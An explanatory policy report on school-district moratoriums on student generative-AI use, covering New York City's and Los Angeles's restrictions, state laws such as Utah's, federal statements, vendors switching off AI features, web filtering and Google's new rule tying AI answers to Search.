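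Waiting a year without using AI does not produce evidence about it. If every district with doubts adopted a moratorium, the studies would come from places that had already decided to use the tools, or from the companies that make them. The products would also keep changing. The Turkish students used a 2023 model. Stronger models can explain better, but they can also do more of a student's work.

Districts can test AI without opening a chatbot to every child. The Tennessee researchers worked within normal lessons, used tutors that withheld answers, and kept a comparison group. For middle schools, a small trial designed this way seems better than either a blanket restriction or a general rollout. The case for waiting is stronger in the early grades, where even a careful trial would start with almost no evidence of a benefit. A district that waits should present its decision as a judgement about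 risk.

### Can either district measure what its restriction does?

The Technology in Schools Coalition is supposed to assess both New York City's moratorium and its high-school pilots, according to the NYC Mayor's Office. However, the "limited evaluation plan" on the school system's policy page covers only the pilots, and the city has not described a method for measuring the moratorium's effect on learning.

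It would be hard to measure the effect on learning now. The moratorium began in every school at once, so the city has no comparison group of children the same age who kept access to AI at school. Ninth-graders are a poor comparison because most of them have almost no AI at school either. Any change in test scores could also come from the new screen-time rules. The coalition must also report in April, before the school year ends.

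The effect is also likely to be small. Suppose a quarter of the children had been using a tutor that raised their scores by 0.08 standard deviations. Taking it away would lower the citywide average by only 0.02, which ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide. The 2027 average could therefore stay flat even if the moratorium did harm, or rise slightly even if it didn't work.

If more classes apply for the pilots than the city can accept, it could learn more by choosing among them by lottery and giving students in every class that applied the same test, to be taken without AI. Choosing the most promising applications instead would fill the pilots with enthusiastic teachers, whose students might have done well anyway.

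Los Angeles has not announced any study of learning. The district's interim chief information officer told Dale that its web filter records how long students spend in each app "to the second". Those records could show whether students moved to other software after the block, but not whether they learned more or how much AI they used on their phones.

Both districts will have a better opportunity to measure AI's effect on learning if they loosen their moratoriums in 2027. They could restore one supervised tool in randomly chosen grades at some schools, as Oreopoulos and Low did in Tennessee, while the other grades used the same software with the AI switched off. Comparing the two groups' scores on a year-end test taken without AI would show what the AI had added. The districts would need to choose the schools before restoring access, so they would have to plan the trial by the summer.

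## How have state and federal officials responded?

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have imposed a moratorium on students' use of generative AI or stopped its districts from adopting one. Several states had limited screen time for young children before New York City and Los Angeles acted, and Utah had also written rules for AI. The most serious proposal for a statewide ban is in New York, where the state education department wants districts to decide. Federal officials have given schools mixed advice, and districts don't have to follow it.

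### What a state can do

A state has roughly four options:

- It can issue guidance. California's model AI policy of July 2026 gives districts a starting point for their own rules.
- It can require every district to adopt a policy. Maryland did this by law in May, and Florida's Board of Education did it by rule on 16 September.
- It can restrict particular uses. Utah's 2026 law limits AI in grading and in students' schoolwork.
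- It can leave the matter to districts, as Arizona largely does.

Arizona could choose to do more. A 2025 state law requires its schools to limit students' use of personal devices during the school day, according to *How States Are Rethinking and Redefining Student Technology Use in Schools* (2026), a survey of state policies by Nicholson and Bloomquist for the Education Commission of the States.

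States were already moving from advice to law before September. Most relied on voluntary guidance in autumn 2025, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *Inside the race to legislate AI in education*, but by the following spring 25 states had pending bills on AI in schools. Many of the bills would require districts to have an AI policy, but this may have little effect on whether districts restrict student use. Under Maryland's law, Frederick County banned student AI use in every grade, while Anne Arundel County drafted a policy that sets no specific limits.

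### Utah's law

Utah's governor signed the Utah Legislature's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026) on 18 March. The law requires the state board of education to publish a model policy that stops teachers from using generative AI to "independently" grade work or to decide on a student's placement, discipline, progress or eligibility for a program. A teacher who reviewed the marks an AI suggested would presumably comply. Klein describes the law more broadly, as banning schools from using AI to grade student work or make high-stakes decisions.

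The ban will also take time to reach classrooms. The state board had until 1 December 2026 to post its model policy, and districts have until 1 July 2027 to adopt it or an amended version. If a district adopts neither, the model policy takes effect there. The board can also withhold some state technology funding from districts that don't comply.

The model policy must prohibit students from using generative AI in academic work unless a teacher authorises it for a specific purpose. Orange County, Florida, has a similar rule. Teachers may use student-facing tools only if their district has approved them, and schools must tell parents in writing when they use generative AI in lessons. A Utah district could probably create its own moratorium by approving no tools for students, but the legislature clearly expected most districts to approve some, since the model policy must also encourage teachers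 to teach with AI. High schools may offer a supervised AI course to students whose parents consent in writing.

*Burbio School Tracker 6/23* (Roche, 2026), a newsletter from a company that collects data on schools, reports that Utah prohibits classroom screen time from kindergarten through third grade. The model policy must prohibit "all screen-time" in those grades, apart from computer science and state tests, but the law defines screen time as using a device without instruction, guidance or interaction from a teacher or other staff member. Teachers can therefore still lead lessons on tablets, but a seven-year-old can't spend half an hour alone with a reading program, whether or not it contains AI. That limit seems sensible, given how little benefit researchers have found for young children who use software alone.

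Another part of the law, in force since 1 July 2026, requires districts to ensure that classroom technology has "significant educational value" before schools use it. Few AI products for young children could pass this test if it were applied strictly. However, the law accepts "evidence, data, or demonstrated educational value" but defines none of them, so a lenient district could approve almost anything.

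### Which other states passed laws in 2026?

Klein cites EdWeek Market Brief's count of seven states that enacted laws on school-issued devices and digital tools, but does not name them all. Whiteboard Advisors' *Screen time legislation is moving fast* identifies six: Utah, Iowa, Tennessee, Alabama, Virginia and Maine. The seventh is probably Indiana or Vermont, both on Roche's list of eleven states.

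| State | Main provisions | Provisions on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Model policy on classroom technology, with limits by grade | Limits on grading, high-stakes decisions and student use |
| Maine | Study of classroom technology | Survey covers schools' policies on generative AI |
| Iowa | Cap of 60 minutes a day on digital instruction, K–5 | None reported |
| Tennessee | Priority for teacher-led instruction, K–5 | None reported |
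| Alabama | Screen-time standards for childcare, pre-K and kindergarten | None reported |
| Virginia | Lessons on screen use and the addictive potential of devices | None reported |
| Indiana (possible seventh) | Priority for teacher-led instruction; parents can add filters at home | None reported |
| Vermont (possible seventh) | Requirements for companies that sell educational technology | Unclear |

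Of the six confirmed laws, only Utah's restricts AI directly. Maine's requires a survey of educators in all 16 counties and a report to the legislature by the start of December. The survey also covers students getting around internet restrictions, so its results could help other states judge whether a web filter is enough to enforce a moratorium.

A limit on devices can still affect the use of AI software. Iowa limits fifth-graders to 60 minutes of classroom screen time a day, so 20 minutes with an AI mathematics tutor would use a third of it. Stateline's *States move to limit classroom screen time* (2026) reports that the cap has exceptions for special education, tests and computer science. Outside those exceptions, a school that kept an AI tutor would have to give up other screen work, so the cap may reduce AI use even if no one has decided that AI is harmful.

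Counts of these laws vary because the trackers include different measures. The *K-12 Leader's Guide to State Screen Time Legislation* from Linewize, a company that sells web filters, lists a one-hour daily limit in New Mexico. That measure is a legislative memorial, which doesn't have the force of law, and Roche describes it as commissioning a study. Whiteboard Advisors counts Idaho among the states that enacted laws on AI in schools in 2026, but doesn't include it in its list of screen-time laws. It also counts New York's RAISE Act, which regulates companies that develop the most advanced AI models and sets no classroom rules for schools.

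### New York's argument over local control

Three committees of the New York State Assembly held a hearing on AI in schools on 1 December. *'Shame on you'* (Clark, 2026) reports that witnesses and lawmakers agreed that someone should regulate it but disagreed about who. No statewide policy binds New York's districts. Paul Cardettino, who coordinates educational technology for the state education department, said that "local districts are best positioned" to choose their curriculum and tools. Daniel Morton-Bentley, the department's counsel, confirmed that the department believes districts are already doing the work.

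Robert Carroll, the Brooklyn Democrat who agreed to serve on the city's technology coalition, criticized the officials for this position. He asked whether the state should have more than 730 separate AI policies, one for each district. A district with a few hundred students can't review dozens of products as New York City did, and has little chance of persuading a large company to change one. Melinda Person, president of New York State United Teachers, told the television station News 12 that the present system is "kind of the wild west", in which the choice of software depends on what companies can sell to a superintendent.

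The department's position has some merit while there is so little evidence. Districts that make different choices can learn from one another, and a local mistake affects fewer children and is easier to reverse. But this approach works only if districts measure how their policies affect learning, and even New York City has no clear plan to do that.

#### The bills

Carroll introduced a bill in November 2025, ten months before the city's announcement. *An Act to amend the education law* (New York State Assembly, 2025) would ban AI in classrooms before ninth grade, the same cut-off as the city's moratorium. A Senate version followed on 30 April 2026 (LegiPlex, *New York Senate Bill S10133*, 2026).

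The bill is stricter than the city's policy. It has no end date, and it defines AI as any machine-based system that makes decisions using "algorithms, machine learning, or any form of data-driven modeling". This would cover predictive software that the city would probably allow, and arguably an ordinary search engine. Students with disabilities could still use AI for diagnosis and some kinds of teaching, but the bill has no exception for children learning English. Teachers could keep using AI for planning.

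If the bill became law in the spring of 2027, it would take effect on 1 July and largely settle whether the city should extend its moratorium.

*An Act to amend the education law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), a bill that Assembly member Yudelka Tapia requested in July, takes a milder approach. It would allow AI in every grade as a supplement to teaching, under a certified educator's direct supervision, and would prohibit schools from using humanoid robots to teach. The robot clause responds to real developments, such as the robot that The Post-Journal (2026) describes in Salamanca, in western New York, which draws only on district-approved material and guides students through their work without completing it for them.

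Tapia's bill would also bar schools from letting AI systems collect face scans or voiceprints, and nobody could keep students' conversations with AI after a lesson ended. Deleting the conversations would protect students' privacy, but it would make it harder to supervise students as closely as the bill demands, because a teacher could not check the next day what a chatbot had told a child.

In August, the teachers' union asked state officials for enforceable statewide rules, with extra protection against AI that mimics human relationships. It was due to argue at the hearing for limits that vary by grade, according to News 12's *The future of AI in New York's schools*. News 12 also expected lawmakers to take up the FOCUS Act in the new session. The bill would limit screen time in class.

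#### Could a statewide ban pass?

Michael Benedetto, who chairs the Assembly's education committee, did not say what he wanted to do about AI, but said he had opposed the state's phone ban because he trusted districts to act. His reluctance could hold up Carroll's bill, which has been with the committee since it was introduced. New York's bills lapse at the end of 2026, so the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it in January.

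The phone ban passed despite Benedetto's doubts because Governor Kathy Hochul pushed for it and the legislature put it in the state budget. An AI rule could take the same route, which makes Hochul's view more important than any one committee chair's. When New York City announced its moratorium, she praised the state's efforts to keep children learning, "not clicking and scrolling", according to Engadget's *NYC bans the use of generative AI tools in public schools*. Her comment is sympathetic to the city's policy but does not promise a state law. The day after the hearing, Evans (2026) reported in *State lawmakers weigh testimony on use of artificial intelligence in schools* that lawmakers were still considering whether to have a statewide policy.

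### Other states since September

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI laws in early September, but they concern safeguards and auditors for AI in general. *AI restrictions spread as K-12 school year begins* (Wickham, 2026) reports that his office did not respond when a news service asked how the laws would affect classrooms. The state has therefore added little for schools since its model policy in July.

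Some California teachers want much more. *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (CalMatters, 2026), a guest commentary published on 2 December, calls for a moratorium until educators have been trained and the state has stronger privacy protections. Unlike the one-year pauses in New York City and Los Angeles, this moratorium would last until those conditions were met. Training the state's teachers could take years, and someone would have to decide when they had received enough training.

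An Illinois bill earlier in the year would have let parents opt their children out of school devices and online assignments, barred companies from training AI on student data, and banned facial recognition in their products. In June, Roche listed it among the measures that states had considered but not enacted. Its privacy provisions overlap with the pledge that Chicago's school board candidates signed, so campaigners may find it easier to get some of these protections from the city's new board than from the state legislature.

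State officials in Illinois and Maryland seem to have said little publicly about moratoriums since September, and Maryland has left Frederick County's ban in place. Arizona's education department has spoken in favor of AI, and experts at Northern Arizona University have written a framework to help districts draft their own policies. ABC15 reports that the latest version recommends AI literacy for all students.

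Florida's parental-consent rule was the strongest action any state took after the announcements, but districts there can still offer AI to every child whose parents agree.

### What might come up in 2027?

Few proposals for 2027 have been written yet, because most legislatures return in January. New York is the only state where a recent bill is known to have proposed a statewide ban on AI before high school. Elsewhere, lawmakers are more likely to revive bills on screen time. Missouri's House voted 143–10 for a bill that would have required school boards to write screen-time policies, but the Senate ran out of time. Oklahoma considered a limit of one hour a day through fifth grade, and a North Carolina bill would have required printed materials through eighth grade.

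No known bill would forbid local moratoriums. A state could partly limit them by requiring schools to teach about AI. In June, *Putting guardrails on AI in education. Bipartisan support for NC legislation* (Taylor and Denning, 2026) found broad support among North Carolina legislators for a bill that would require such teaching and set ethical limits. A district under such a law could probably still restrict chatbots, as New York City does.

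State deadlines may affect the number of restrictions more than any of these bills. Districts in Utah and Florida must have AI rules in place by 1 July 2027, and Utah districts must first take public comment at a public meeting. Parents who want a ban will be able to argue for one when the board has to make a decision. In Frederick County, such appeals were enough to turn a proposed limited ban into a full one.

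### What federal officials have said

Federal law bars the US Department of Education from controlling what schools teach, so most of what federal officials have said about classroom AI is advice. The federal government can still offer districts money and enforce civil-rights and privacy law.

President Donald Trump signed an executive order in 2025 that called for AI throughout elementary and secondary education and for training teachers to use it. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't compel school boards, but it could still influence districts if agencies favour grant applicants who plan to use AI. A district with a moratorium might then miss some grants, though it could also apply for money for teacher training, which neither New York City nor Los Angeles has restricted.

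In May 2026 the administration's Office of the Surgeon General also recommended that schools limit students' screen time to improve their focus, learning and health. Kirsten Baesler, the assistant secretary for elementary and secondary education, later urged schools to consider a tool's "educational value" as well as how many minutes students spend on it. Klein presents the two statements as a sign of disagreement within the administration.

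A district could follow both recommendations by dropping software that doesn't help and limiting the time spent on the rest. Utah's law takes roughly this approach. But neither recommendation is binding, and they don't settle harder cases. If students gain a little from using an AI tutor for 20 minutes a day, for example, their district could cite Baesler to keep it or the Surgeon General's office to remove it.

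At a US Senate hearing in June, experts said districts lack resources for AI training. The hearing created no obligations for districts, although hearings can lead to legislation or funding. Funding for training would address one of the better arguments for a pause, that teachers aren't ready. Federal authorities have more direct power over technology companies than over school districts, and lawmakers have asked for a federal investigation of Google.

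First Lady Melania Trump has been more enthusiastic than any of these officials. At a White House summit, she appeared with a humanoid robot and imagined a future robot teacher called Plato, always available and patient, that would teach children the classics. Tapia's bill would keep such robot teachers out of New York's classrooms.

### Support from both parties

By April, Republican and Democratic lawmakers in at least 17 states had introduced or backed bills to limit screen time, let parents opt out, restrict AI or otherwise examine classroom technology, according to Education Week's *Welcome to the ‘Funky’ Politics of the Tech in Schools Debate* (2026). The article points out that New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, ended up on the same side as Utah's very conservative legislature.

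Utah's bill received 68 votes in the 75-seat House, according to FastDemocracy's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026), and Missouri's received 143 in the 163-seat House. Republicans control both chambers, but neither bill could have received that many votes without Democrats. Lance Izumi of the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank in California, told Wickham that "slowing the introduction of AI into the classroom makes sense" because nobody has tracked its long-term effects on learning, which is much the same reason Mamdani gave.

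Mamdani also objects to AI companies profiting from schools, while Utah's law puts more weight on parents' consent and teacher-led lessons. These priorities can support the same rule for second-graders but quite different rules for teenagers. Utah is willing to let older students use AI with a teacher's permission, and Florida, also Republican-controlled, leaves much of the choice to parents.

The parties are also divided internally. Carroll and Benedetto, both Democrats, disagree about whether the state should overrule its districts. Republican state lawmakers have restricted classroom technology despite Trump's enthusiasm for AI.

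Bipartisan support is much better established for limits on young children's screen time than for moratoriums on student AI use. The two largest moratoriums are in heavily Democratic cities, although Katy, in Republican-led Texas, had already restricted generative AI for younger children. A school board elsewhere could adopt a similar rule without obviously taking a party's side. Passing a statewide ban looks harder, since Carroll's bill has not passed after more than a year in a legislature his own party controls.

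## How have education-technology companies responded, and can districts switch AI off?

Districts can keep chatbots off the laptops and accounts they manage, and they can have AI switched off in some of the products they buy. They have less control over AI in everyday software such as Canva and PowerPoint, and almost none over a student's own phone. By late October, a handful of New York City's suppliers said they had turned off AI features to comply with the moratorium, while several others said they had no such features. Microsoft and Anthropic have offered districts stronger contract terms, which protect students' data but do not remove AI from classrooms.

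### Four ways to restrict AI

The quickest way for a district to block AI is a web filter. Filter companies sort websites into categories, and the district chooses which to block. The filter can run on the district's network, on each device, or in the browser profile that loads when a student signs in with a school account. A basic filter works by web address, so it can block a standalone chatbot site but not an AI button inside a site the class needs.

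A district can also limit what a student's account can do. Many schools use Google or Microsoft for email and documents, and administrators can turn individual services on or off for a group of accounts, such as all middle-school students. The limit applies wherever the student signs in. However, the company decides which services administrators can turn off and what else turns off with them. Google announced in November that schools that block its AI features will also lose Google Search.

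Embedded AI has to be switched off in the product itself, sometimes by an administrator in the settings and sometimes only by the vendor. This works only if the AI is a separate feature. A mathematics program can still function without a chatbot beside its exercises, but a program in which AI writes every exercise would have little left.

If the AI can't be turned off, the district can drop the product. This is the surest way to remove the AI, but it also takes the most away from students, who lose the product's other features, including ordinary practice that may provide most of the benefit.

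| Method | School laptop | Personal laptop with school login | Private phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web filter | Blocks listed sites | Blocks them if the filter is part of the school profile | Works only on school Wi-Fi |
| Account limits | Remove services from the school account | Same | Apply only in the school account |
| AI switched off in a product | Removes the feature | Same | Applies only in the school's version of the product |
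| Product dropped | Removes the whole product | Same | No effect on the student's own apps |

### From a school laptop to a private phone

If a tenth-grader in Los Angeles wants a chatbot to write her history essay and types its address into a district Chromebook, she gets a page saying that the category is not permitted, according to *Three Years to Adopt, One Summer to Undo* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog commentary on the moratoriums.

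At home she tries her own laptop, where she is still signed in to her district profile. The district's filter comes with the profile, so she sees the same page. Blume reports that Douglas Le, the district's interim chief information officer, told board members that staff can also track AI use on a personal device while the student is logged in to a district account.

She then signs out of the profile, and the filter no longer applies. If the district had switched off the AI tutor in her mathematics program, it would still be off when she logged in to that program. But this would hardly matter, because she could open a free chatbot in another tab.

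A student can also use a chatbot on her phone at school. The district could block it on school Wi-Fi but not on mobile data, so a phone ban is more useful here than any filter. New York's statewide ban keeps phones out of lessons, and Chancellor Samuels said the AI policy did not change it. But the ban doesn't apply at home, where students do much of their writing.

Schools had this problem before ChatGPT. State Senator Jabari Brisport said that when he taught mathematics, students could photograph a problem with an app called Photomath and get both the answer and the steps to copy out. He said the school system gave teachers no policy on the app, according to a transcript from the NYC Mayor's Office.

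### Is there a light switch?

Victor Lee, the Stanford education professor, told Klein that switching off generative AI in a school would be very hard and might be impossible. His main reason is that the technology has spread into software that few people think of as AI. Predictive text, for example, used to rely on an older, simpler kind of AI. Some versions now use generative AI, and a student who accepts a suggested word may not notice any difference.

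Other AI features are easier to see but still hard to remove. Canva and PowerPoint use generative AI to help with images and layouts. Some translation apps and text-to-speech programs also use it, so a strict ban could take away tools that English learners and students with disabilities need. Even a website with no AI features may contain AI-written text, labeled or not.

Search summaries are a good test of Lee's argument because several districts have tried to remove them. Los Angeles at first told students not to interact with Google's AI Overviews, but this rule was weak because students see the answer before they can decide to ignore it. Rubin's *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI* reported on 19 November that the district had since disabled them.

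Fairfax County, Virginia, built a browser plug-in that hides AI answers in students' search results. The school district in Niles, Michigan, built a similar tool and posted it online early in 2026 for anyone to use. Its instructions explain how to install the tool across a district, how to keep students from turning it off, and what to do when Google changes its search page, which the district warns happens often. Securly, a company that sells web filters to schools, announced on 4 November that its filter now blocks both AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

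Districts can remove a feature that its maker did not design to be removable, but they have to keep removing it. Fairfax, the country's ninth-largest district, can employ people to do this. A small district would depend on the technology director in Niles, or on a filter company, to keep up with Google's changes.

Lee is right about generative AI as a whole, because none of the four methods can find AI-written text on an ordinary website. But the districts are attempting something easier. Lee himself thinks a ban mostly means turning off chatbots and tools that do a student's work, which Los Angeles did with a filter it already had. Kelly Clancy, the New York parent campaigner, called it "a lazy argument" to say schools shouldn't try because AI is in everything. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, also thinks districts can turn off the most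 problematic features, although she would rather leave the decision to schools or communities than to a very large district.

Lee also predicted "weird, unexpected edge cases" in which a teacher, student or parent asks whether a tool is allowed because part of it seems to use generative AI. These cases may be the more lasting problem, because someone has to decide each one and the answer can change when the vendor updates the software.

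Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise compared banning AI in school tools to removing added sugar from food, according to K-12 Dive. He meant that AI is everywhere. American food labels list added sugar, so shoppers can avoid it, but schools have had no equally reliable labels for AI. New York has started to require vendors to disclose what their AI tools can do, according to Education Week.

Such a disclosure can quickly go out of date. EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, found that vendors are rapidly adding AI to them. Apfel reports in *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* that EdReports' chief academic officer, Courtney Allison, said behind-the-scenes updates make it hard for schools to be sure a product works. The same updates could restore a feature that a district had switched off, so one check in September isn't enough for a moratorium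 that lasts until summer.

### What happened to New York's 38 products?

On 6 July, Samuels asked New York City principals to stop buying educational software until the city had finished its AI guidance, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026). The freeze lasted nearly two months. On 2 September, Mayor Mamdani announced that the city would discontinue or disable the AI in "more than 38" programs that it had previously allowed. Ailish Brady, his education adviser, said the city would turn off a product's AI where possible and otherwise remove the product from schools.

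The mayor did not name the programs. *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) reported on 23 October that Chalkbeat had obtained the list after more than a month of requests. The list includes widely used reading and mathematics curriculums, assessment tools, and a chatbot that the city's Education Department developed. The department said that its restrictions apply to generative AI features for students and not necessarily to whole products, so "barred" is too strong a word for most of them.

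Chalkbeat contacted all 38 companies. A handful said they had already turned off their AI and had the city's permission to keep operating in schools. Several others insisted they did not use the kind of AI the policy prohibits and said they didn't know why they were on the list. The department was still working with companies to find out whether their features could be disabled. If a handful means about five, roughly one in eight had been cleared seven weeks after the announcement.

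The disputes may partly be about definitions. A company whose software only predicts which exercise a child should do next, or offers AI only to teachers, would have a fair complaint, because the moratorium covers neither. But companies also have an interest in reading the policy narrowly. AI was mainly a selling point until this year, and a vendor that wants to keep its New York customers now has a reason to play down the same feature.

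#### Amira

Amira, the AI reading tutor, was in 222 New York schools in September, about one in seven. Council member Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints the previous year from parents whose children were talking to AI programs to learn to read.

It is unclear what version of Amira, if any, these schools now have. Brady said the city would turn off Amira's AI. The coalition that campaigned for the moratorium understood that the city was ending its use of Amira altogether and said it was relieved, K-12 Dive reported. The company had contacted the Education Department to ask what the policy meant for its product, according to Chalkbeat (2026).

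Amira relies on more than one kind of AI. Software can recognise a misread word without generating anything, so the program could perhaps keep listening and lose only the parts that compose a response. This would satisfy the wording of the policy but leave one of the parents' original complaints unresolved. The petition that Haimson posted objected to Amira because it collects children's voices, and said that schools use it without the parental input that state guidance calls for. A version without generative AI might still record every child who reads to it.

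#### HMH

HMH, formerly Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, publishes Into Reading, the most popular of the three reading programs that New York's elementary schools must choose from. Brady named HMH and Amira as companies whose AI the city would turn off. An HMH spokesperson replied that "there is no student-facing AI in Into Reading."

Both statements could be true if the AI is in other HMH products or in tools for teachers. If so, the moratorium changes nothing for a second-grader using Into Reading. If HMH is wrong about its product, the city would struggle to carry out its threat to remove it, because replacing a main reading curriculum in the middle of a year is harder than dropping a tutoring program. Schools might manage with printed materials while HMH fixed the digital version.

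#### What the list leaves out

The 38 products all have citywide contracts. Principals can also make smaller purchases directly from vendors, so the list probably misses some products that individual schools bought. Officials admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI the city's 1,600 schools were using. They had surveyed schools about it but declined to release the results.

New purchases are easier to control. Requests for education technology under $25,000 now go through an extra review by the department's technology, legal and contracts staff. Lindsey Oates, a deputy chancellor, warned principals that these reviews would take time. New York City Public Schools also says schools may not accept free software that a vendor would normally charge for. Without this rule, a company could get around the purchasing controls by giving its AI away for a year so that teachers get used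 to it.

The larger gap is in software that schools already own. Michael Mulgrew, who leads New York City's teachers' union, worried that schools and teachers would have to "figure out after the fact" whether the software they use fits the policy. Staff can look up approved tools on a portal that requires a work login, but parents have to ask the principal.

It was also unclear in September how officials would decide whether a company had removed enough of its AI. The city could ask each vendor for a student login, test the product and repeat the test after every major update. Without such a check, it has to rely on the companies' word. Some campaigners have already lost patience. On 16 October, *Problematic ed tech products now approved for use for NYC schools* (Haimson, 2026) included the high-school AI pilots among the products Haimson objected to and advised parents on pushing back.

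### What companies said and what they changed

| Company | What it said | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| A handful of companies on New York's list | They had complied with the policy | Turned off AI features in city schools by late October 2026 |
| HMH | Into Reading has no student-facing AI | No reported change |
| Amira | It wanted the city to clarify the policy | Unclear |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | They would meet a teachers' union's standards | Contract terms that districts can add, from September 2026 |
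| Securly | Schools want control over AI | Filter blocks AI Overviews and AI Mode, from November 2026 |
| MagicSchool | Children could form unhealthy relationships with its chatbot | Withdrew the chatbot Raina from students by February 2026 |

MagicSchool made the most drastic change, removing Raina for students everywhere about seven months before the two moratoriums. New York's suppliers have switched features off for only one customer. Other districts would benefit more if those suppliers let every district do the same. New York's school budget of about $40 billion gives vendors a strong reason to build an off switch, and a vendor that has built one would find it hard to tell a smaller district that it isn't possible.

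Clancy argued, much as Klein did, that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Jones hoped the moratoriums would lead to ideas for safe school products, and said of current products that "we're just not even close." The few companies that complied in New York lend modest support to Clancy's view. Their compliance shows that vendors will remove AI to keep a very large customer, but it doesn't yet show that they will design it differently.

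Makers of student AI tools can also adapt by giving teachers more control, as Brisk Teaching and MagicSchool already do. Khan Academy has instead built Khanmigo further into students' practice. That could make the tutor more useful, but it might also make it harder for a district to use the exercises without the AI.

Companies can still sell AI to teachers, since neither city's moratorium covers teachers' planning. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Teachers, and Anthropic offers Claude for Teachers. A district might switch off a company's student product and keep paying for its teacher product. It is unclear whether any company has lost a contract because of the moratoriums.

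#### Microsoft's contract terms

On 9 September, a week after the two cities acted, Microsoft agreed to a set of privacy and safety standards written by the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union. Districts can add them to an existing Microsoft contract as a legally binding rider. Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, reports that the ten principles include:

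- A ban on using students' or teachers' data to train AI models.
- A ban on companion-style chatbots designed to create emotional attachment.
- Notice of a data breach within 72 hours.
- A right for schools to end the agreement and seek damages if the company breaks the terms.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has since adopted the same standards. The moratoriums probably didn't cause Microsoft's agreement, which came a week later, because a union and a company would need longer than that to negotiate ten principles. The wider backlash that led to the moratoriums is a more likely cause. The union has supported both the standards and New York's policy. According to Mamdani, its president, Randi Weingarten, issued a statement backing the policy on the day he announced it.

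Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools, said about two dozen districts had expressed interest in the rider by 2 December. That is about 0.2% of American districts, and they had not necessarily signed it. Microsoft also published a guide for parents that day, explaining how schools use its AI and what controls educators have.

Spelhaug accepted part of the case for restriction, saying AI can hold back students' progress when schools use it "in a casual way" without oversight from teachers. He also called it valuable when it helps students dig deeper into their material. The rider does little to prevent such casual use. It governs what Microsoft does with data and which kinds of chatbot the company may supply, but a student could still ask a compliant chatbot to write an essay. Clancy called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that failed to address AI's effects on learning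 and well-being.

She is right about learning, but the rider offers some privacy protection. A district that keeps using AI would be better off with it, and a district with a moratorium could still use it to protect teachers' data. The right to damages is worth most against a company as large as Microsoft. Los Angeles paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, which later filed for bankruptcy, so the district might have recovered very little under a similar clause.

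#### Filter companies

The backlash has created business for companies that sell filters. Tammy Wincup, Securly's chief executive, said the company had been working on AI filters for about two years. She was surprised by the strong reaction to Google's new policy, because filter companies had for decades been "having to hack all of these pieces" to make them suitable for schools. Every new restriction gives districts another reason to buy a filter, so these companies are useful sources on what filters can block but less reliable on whether blocking is enough.

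#### Advocates and trade groups

Education-technology advocates disagreed about the moratoriums. Brizard, the most critical, said New York and Los Angeles were "asking the wrong questions" and that schools should train adults to guide students' use of AI. Erin Mote, who leads the nonprofit InnovateEDU, saw New York's pause as a chance to gather evidence about which tools improve learning. She objected mainly to screen-time limits that count minutes without considering how students use that time.

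The industry group Tech:NYC was also fairly relaxed about the policy. Its head, Julie Samuels, did not think it would keep technology skills out of the city's schools, and called AI and technology "central to New York's economic future", according to BK Reader. The group has some reason to hold back, because high-school career courses can still use AI and Samuels has agreed to serve on the city's technology coalition. ISTE had already responded to parents' worries with its June pledge.

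#### A harder test for vendors

New York has also promised a review that could affect companies more than the 38 switch-offs. The city said it would examine all of its technology and bar any tool that is not "mission-critical to learning", K-12 Dive reported. The review is supposed to consider safety, ethics, user feedback, and evidence that the tool improves teaching and learning. Producing that evidence takes longer than turning off a feature to satisfy the moratorium.

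Most vendors seem poorly prepared to show that their AI features work. EdReports looked at ten that had added AI to their teaching materials, and only one offered third-party evidence that its AI features improved results. But New York's existing software review does not yet judge whether products help students learn. Until it does, a vendor can keep a product in classrooms by removing its AI, even if the rest of the product has never been shown to work.

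## What did Google's rule on AI and Search change?

Google's new rule gives school districts more control over its Gemini chatbot but no way to offer students Google Search without AI. From early 2027, Gemini and Search will both be off in students' school accounts until an administrator turns them on. A district that turns on Search will also get its AI-written answers. Los Angeles was already removing AI Overviews from students' searches by 19 November 2026, and Chicago promised on 3 December to do the same.

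### What did Google announce?

Phillips (2026) announced the change on Google's blog on 3 November, in *Designing responsible AI for learning*. It covers four products: Gemini, a study tool called Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Google Classroom, and Search. Google says students' access will be "entirely off" unless their school's administrators enable a product, as quoted in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026).

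Google promised to send schools more details in the coming months but did not name a start date. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) attributes the early-2027 date to the New York Times, while LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026) gives January.

The first reports suggested that schools had to accept or reject the four products together. That afternoon, ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students at schools* (2026) reported that opting out of AI tools would also mean losing Search. By evening, Ortutay (2026), in *Google will cut off search access for students at schools*, explained that administrators could turn each product on or off separately. Google confirmed on X that a district could use Search without Gemini or Gemini Notebook. But Search would still include AI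 Overviews and the chatbot-style AI Mode.

*Google Forcing AI on Students Is BS* (Mir, 2026), a commentary for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes this as Google backtracking. Google may only have given a clearer explanation, since the passage Schwartz quoted that morning doesn't say whether the products come as a package.

The rule mostly changes the defaults. Google had turned Gemini on for many younger students in August, although districts could turn it off at any time. Google had also told parents in an earlier guide that school administrators could switch Search on or off. But administrators couldn't keep Search and remove its AI. The Next Web reported over the summer that no such setting existed, weeks before New York City and Los Angeles announced their moratoriums. Google therefore refused to create an AI-free version of Search as more districts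 began to want one, rather than taking away one that schools had been using.

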